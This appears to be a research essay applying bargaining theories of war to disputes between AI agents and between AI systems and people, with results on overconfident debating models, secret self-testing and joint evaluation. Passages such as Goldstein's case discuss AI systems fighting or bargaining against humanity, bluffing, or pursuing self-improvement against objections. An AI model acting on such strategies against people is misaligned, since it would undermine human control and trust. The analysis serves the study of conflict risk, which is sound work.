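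Foreseeing a change in strength is different from expecting to discover how strong each agent already is. When p is equally likely to turn out to be 0.4 or 0.8, neither agent expects to do worse on average once the truth is known. If both instead expect p to rise from 0.6 to 0.8, B expects its share to shrink and may want to fight before that happens. Goldstein thinks such shifts are likely between people and AI systems, particularly if AI capabilities improve in sudden jumps. A dispute over whether an AI system may improve itself would be especially hard to settle, because any compromise would make the system stronger.

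Fearon points out that an expected shift in power is not enough to explain a war. The rising side doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions now and promise more later. An explanation must also include the reason the other side can't rely on that promise.

### When someone else knows

Two agents may be equally ignorant while a third party knows the answer. A developer could have thousands of test results that its model has never seen. This makes no difference if the developer stays out of the dispute. But suppose B's developer knows that p is 0.4 and instructs B to refuse anything below 0.55. B then behaves like an agent that knows it is strong, even if it doesn't know the reason for the instruction. If the total cost of fighting is 0.10, no voluntary procedure could guarantee peace. To judge whether ignorance is shared, A has to consider what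 B, its developer and its owner know.

The third party could also be a hidden ally. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes a study of secret alliances by Bas and Schub, which uses the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 as an example. Serbia counted on Russian support against Austria-Hungary but did not know that Germany had secretly committed to supporting its opponent. Bas and Schub argue that Serbia and Austria-Hungary's different expectations about Germany made the crisis worse. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it measured its opponent's machines accurately but didn't know that a larger system would lend the opponent more.

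A developer that knows p can also help by telling both agents at once. If both believe it, they again have the same estimate and can bargain from there. Telling only one agent would create the imbalance that shared ignorance avoids.

### Goldstein's case against optimism about AI and humanity

Goldstein considers whether shared ignorance might prevent conflict between humanity and AI systems with broadly human-level power. The strength of such systems would be hard to measure because biological and chemical weapons might not affect them and nobody fully understands how they plan. They can also behave unexpectedly in new situations and may make decisions far faster than people can. An optimist could reply that all this makes the outcome as hard for the AI systems to predict as it is for people, so both might arrive at similar odds.

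Goldstein gives two main reasons to doubt that shared ignorance prevents conflict. AI systems and people may analyse the same data with very different methods and reach different answers. People may also be overconfident, because those who see AI systems as obedient tools may never seriously consider that one could fight or bargain, and so would in effect put their own chance of victory at 1.

In Goldstein's version of the bargaining model, a war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, so we can calculate when a mistake like this prevents a deal. If war destroys 20 percent, people who are certain of winning will insist on 0.8 of the prize, leaving 0.2 for the AI system. An AI system that puts its own chance of winning at 0.4 expects 0.32 from fighting, so it will not accept. Peace would require it to put its chance at 0.25 or less.

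Bluffing adds to the problem, and Goldstein suggests that it may have more effect than usual when there is so little reliable evidence about AI capabilities to check a claim against.

The argument about different methods seems stronger than the one about certainty. People might ignore the possibility of conflict beforehand, but an AI system that was already making demands would give them a reason to reconsider. A difference in how the two sides weigh evidence could persist, because each side would apply its own method to any new evidence. Goldstein therefore proposes, among other remedies, designing AI systems that analyse information similarly to people.

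### Would similar agents agree?

Two agents built from the same model should weigh most evidence alike, which ought to make it easier for them to agree about p. But they might also share a tendency to overrate themselves, which would push their estimates apart because each would favour its own side.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested ten language models in three-round debates on public policy. After each speech, the models estimated their chances of winning, usually in private. Different models debated each other in one set of 60 debates, and each model debated a copy of itself in the other sets. The last column applies the formula for combined optimism to the average final estimates.

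| Debate | Average estimate after first speech | Average estimate after last speech | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% | Combined optimism at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 0.67 |
| Copies told that they were equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% | 0.50 |
| The same, with estimates visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 0.48 |
| Copies told that each had a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% | 0.14 |

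Private information can't explain these averages. One side of a debate may have good reason to be confident, but only one side can win, so well-calibrated estimates of each side's chance of winning would average 50 percent. This is true even though Prasad and Nguyen's AI judges were unreliable and favoured the side opposing the motion about 70 percent of the time.

If the copies carried their final estimates into a dispute, no division could satisfy both unless a contest would destroy about half the prize. Even copies told that their chances were equal grew more confident as they argued. Their estimates started at 50 percent on average, but they ended with a combined optimism of 0.14, more than the total cost of 0.10 in the running example.

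Models debating copies of themselves were less overconfident than those debating different models, but similarity may not be the reason. Prasad and Nguyen told them that their opponent was equally capable, which could have lowered their estimates by itself. Giving both sides the same explicit odds reduced overconfidence the most. Asking models to consider why their opponent might win also helped, reducing the rise in confidence during a debate to about 3 points.

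The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and they lost nothing by overstating their chances. Arguing for a position may also have made them more confident than planning an attack or measuring an opponent's defences would. But the copies differed only in the side they argued, so the experiment is still fairly direct evidence that agents with the same design can reach different estimates.

Agents with a common design could ask another copy, with no stake in the dispute, to estimate p for both of them. Models tend to make more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general, so an uninvolved copy might be less biased. Its estimate could still be wrong, but if both agents accept it, the error shifts the bargaining range without closing it.

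## What changes when an agent can secretly test itself?

Shared ignorance prevents a contest only as long as neither agent investigates, and B has a reason to. In the example where p is 0.6 and B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.20, A offers 0.29 and B accepts if neither agent knows the cost. If B can privately find out its cost before it answers, perhaps by simulating the damage to its jobs, it still accepts when the cost is 0.20. When the cost is 0.02, B expects 0.38 from a contest, so it refuses and gains 0.09. That happens half the time, so the test is worth 0.045 to B.

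When p is either 0.4 or 0.8 and a contest costs each side 0.05, A offers 0.35. If B finds that p is 0.4, it expects 0.55 from fighting, which is 0.20 more than the offer. This again happens half the time, so the test is worth 0.10. The figure is higher because B's prospects vary more in this example, so it doesn't show that learning about strength is always worth more than learning about cost.

What B tests does matter to A. Before B answers, A expects 0.55 from a contest in both examples. If B refuses because its cost is low, a contest is still worth 0.55 to A. If B refuses because p is 0.4, a contest is worth only 0.35 to A, because the refusal is also evidence that A is less likely to win. B's testing therefore lowers A's average payoff from 0.71 to 0.63 when the cost is unknown, and from 0.65 to 0.50 when p is unknown.

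These figures are for a fixed offer from A. If A suspects that B has tested itself, A may change its offer, and that changes whether the test is worth running.

### How suspicion changes the offer

In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) analyse this problem for states, which learn about their own strength from exercises, weapons tests and proxy wars. They note that one purpose of Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises was to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be.

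In a model by Gibilisco and colleagues, chance sets B's strength and neither side sees it. B can then pay to learn it. A makes a single offer without knowing whether B has paid or what it found, and B accepts or fights. They show that the best offer to an untested B is also the one that gives B the most reason to test. That offer is just enough to make B indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when new information is most likely to change B's decision.

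They assume that B's strength could lie anywhere in a range, but their reasoning also works for the example with two possible costs. If A were sure that B had tested, A would offer 0.20. The test would then be worthless to B, because an irresolute B gets 0.20 whether it accepts or fights, and a resolute B fights with or without the test. If A were sure that B had not tested, A would offer 0.29, and the test would be worth 0.045 to B. So when the test costs less than 0.045, A can't be sure whether B has tested.

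In equilibrium, B tests itself 78 percent of the time, and A sometimes offers 0.29 and sometimes 0.20. If the test costs 0.03, A offers 0.29 two-thirds of the time, so B's expected gain from testing equals the cost. A contest follows 46 percent of the time. Some of these contests are accidental. A makes a low offer meant for a B that knows it is irresolute, but B has not tested itself and refuses.

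B gains nothing from being able to test itself here. It averages 0.29 net of testing, the same as if testing were impossible, while A's average falls from 0.71 to about 0.65.

### Cheap tests and expensive ones

Gibilisco and colleagues find that contests are most likely when the cost of testing is moderate, even though B tests more often as that cost falls. The table applies their formulas to an earlier example, in which p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and the agents have equal costs of fighting.

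| Total cost of a contest | Chance of a contest if the test costs less than 0.0125 | If it costs between 0.0125 and 0.05 | If it costs more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | Falls from 78% to 44% as the test gets dearer | 0% |
| 0.3 | 25% | Rises from 25% to 40% as the test gets dearer | 0% |

B always tests when the test is cheapest, never when it is dearest, and sometimes in between.

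When a contest would destroy only 0.1, A risks offering just 0.25 if it thinks B has tested, instead of the 0.35 it would offer an untested B. An untested B always refuses 0.25, but a B that tests may find that it is weak enough to accept. Testing therefore prevents some contests in this case, so the risk of a contest is slightly higher when B sometimes skips the test than when it always tests.

When a contest would destroy 0.3, A is more eager to avoid one and offers a B that has tested itself 0.35 instead of 0.25. B fights only if it has tested itself and found that it is strong. As testing takes more resources, B tests less often but A also offers less, and the lower offers have the larger effect.

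### When B's secret also affects A's prospects

Gibilisco and colleagues vary how much of B's unknown strength affects both sides' chances of winning and how much affects only B's costs. The more of it affects the chances of winning, the less often B tests. This is because A's best offers to a tested and an untested B are then further apart, so even a suspicion that B has tested moves A's offer further from the one that makes testing most worthwhile.

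In the first two rows of the table below, a contest is worth either 0.38 or 0.20 to B, so these rows differ only in the kind of secret. The last row has a wider range of strengths.

| What B could find out | Value of the test if A does not suspect it | How often B tests | Chance of a contest if the test costs 0.01 | If it costs 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its cost is 0.02 or 0.20 | 0.045 | 78% | 56% | 46% |
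| Whether p is 0.6 or 0.78 | 0.045 | 61% | 61% | 43% |
| Whether p is 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.10 | 50% | 70% | 60% |

B tests less when p is the unknown because A loses less if it makes a low offer by mistake. A contest with an untested B is worth 0.64 to A when p could be either 0.6 or 0.78, compared with 0.55 when only B's cost is unknown. A is therefore willing to make the low offer at a lower probability that B has tested.

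Less testing does not always mean fewer contests. Uncertainty about p produces more contests than uncertainty about B's cost when the test costs 0.01, and slightly fewer when it costs 0.03. In the full model, greater initial uncertainty about costs sometimes makes war less likely, because it can lead B to test itself and discover that it should accept a low offer, but greater initial uncertainty about p never does.

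### Agreeing not to test

In the example with unknown costs, both agents could benefit if B gave up testing. B would still average 0.29, and A would gain about 0.06, which it could share with B. But A would have to believe that B had not tested itself. If B had secretly done so and found a cost of 0.20, it would prefer to pass as untested, because it would then get 0.29 instead of 0.20. Gibilisco and colleagues doubt that an agent could credibly claim ignorance when untested agents get better offers. Where tested agents get better offers, B might instead publicise that it has tested itself but keep the results secret, as a state can do with military exercises.

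If A makes its offer before B can test itself, A can sometimes offer enough that B chooses not to test. Suppose the test costs 0.03 and A offers 0.32. Testing then gives B an even chance of gaining 0.06, and this expected gain of 0.03 only equals the test's cost. B accepts without testing, A keeps 0.68, and both do better than when B could test before the offer. Gibilisco and colleagues think this order of moves fits a scheduled summit better than a fluid crisis. An AI agent could try to create this order by making an offer that expires before a test could finish, though this is an inference from their model.

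Openly staying ignorant can also make a threat believable. *Essays on Information and Conflict* (Lindsey, 2016) studies an attacker that would benefit from war only if it is strong and the war is short. The defender knows the truth and sees whether the attacker investigates. If the attacker investigates, there is no war, because the defender concedes if the attacker would fight and refuses otherwise. An attacker that is already optimistic may do better by not investigating, because its threats are then believable even when war would in fact hurt it. Sometimes the defender concedes to these threats, and sometimes the two sides fight.

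Lindsey's example is the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1994. American officials were confident that North Korea would lose a war, but they feared that its leaders did not know this. The United States agreed to supply reactors worth four to five billion dollars. The tactic fails if the attacker is too likely to have secretly learned that it would lose, because the defender will then treat its threats as bluffs.

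This differs from shared ignorance because the defender already knows what the attacker does not. It also gives the attacker a bad incentive to stop looking once early news is encouraging. Lindsey's model is about states, but a developer might likewise stop evaluating its agent after one good result.

### Testing together

If A and B run the test together and both see the result, B has nothing more to learn by testing in secret. A can then offer B just enough to avoid a contest, whatever the result. Ignoring the resources the test uses, both agents do as well on average as under shared ignorance. Publishing the result before bargaining starts has the same effect if both agents believe it.

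The agents need to agree to this before either has tested alone. If B already knows it is weak, it has reason to refuse, and A may not be able to tell whether B is refusing because it is weak or because it doesn't want to expose trade secrets.

A joint test can help even when its results are imprecise. Suppose it shows only that B's cost is equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.14. A still offers 0.29, but a secret test is now worth only 0.015 to B, less than the 0.02 it costs, so B would not run one. Imprecise results are riskier if B already knows its strength, because A and B then no longer revise the same estimate. In that case, Fey's finding that a skirmish can raise the chance of war also applies to noisy results from a training exercise.

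Making tests visible may also discourage them. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) models a party that can gather evidence and then choose whether to show it. When gathering is secret and cheap enough, the party gathers only very coarse evidence. If others can see it gathering evidence, it gathers none, even when the evidence is free. Requiring B to announce its tests might therefore leave both sides ignorant instead of informing them.

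### Who sees the results for AI agents?

An AI agent's developer usually knows more about its tests than outsiders do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

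Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors that November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that the arrangement falls short of the company's pledge.

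These evaluations were designed to assess safety, not to inform bargaining, so applying the model to them is an inference. It suggests that private evaluations could put a developer in B's position. If the developer tells its agent the results, or just which offers to refuse, an opponent cannot know whether the agent is informed. Disclosing that an evaluation took place, but not its findings, would remove only part of this uncertainty.

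Joint testing is closer to the remedy in the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, propose requiring organisations whose agents share an environment under common rules to test them together in a sandbox and share the results. Where this isn't possible, they suggest that an organisation test its agent against simulated opponents, such as copies of itself. In a dispute, that fallback would be a private test and could recreate the problem that joint testing solves.

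Taking part in a test does not guarantee equal knowledge of the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by a network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running any models. If B's developer ran a joint test in this way, A would have to trust that the developer had not tried the test privately beforehand or left out some of the results.

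A neutral testing environment might help. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. A similar system could perhaps release a result to both owners at once, but it could not stop either owner from running another test elsewhere.

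### Finding out what an agent will bear

Resolve is harder to test in advance. Gibilisco and colleagues note that before the Gulf War and the invasion of Iraq, American administrations privately tried to estimate how much war would hurt them politically at home, and that such estimates can be wrong. A developer could try something similar by putting copies of B through staged disputes.

If B discovers which offers it will refuse only when it faces an ultimatum, A runs the same risk as if B had known all along. A promise by B not to test itself would then not reduce A's risk, but a joint rehearsal might, because A could see which offers B refuses before making a real one. The rehearsal would have to reproduce the pressure of a real dispute, since GPT-5.2, for example, became much more aggressive under a deadline.
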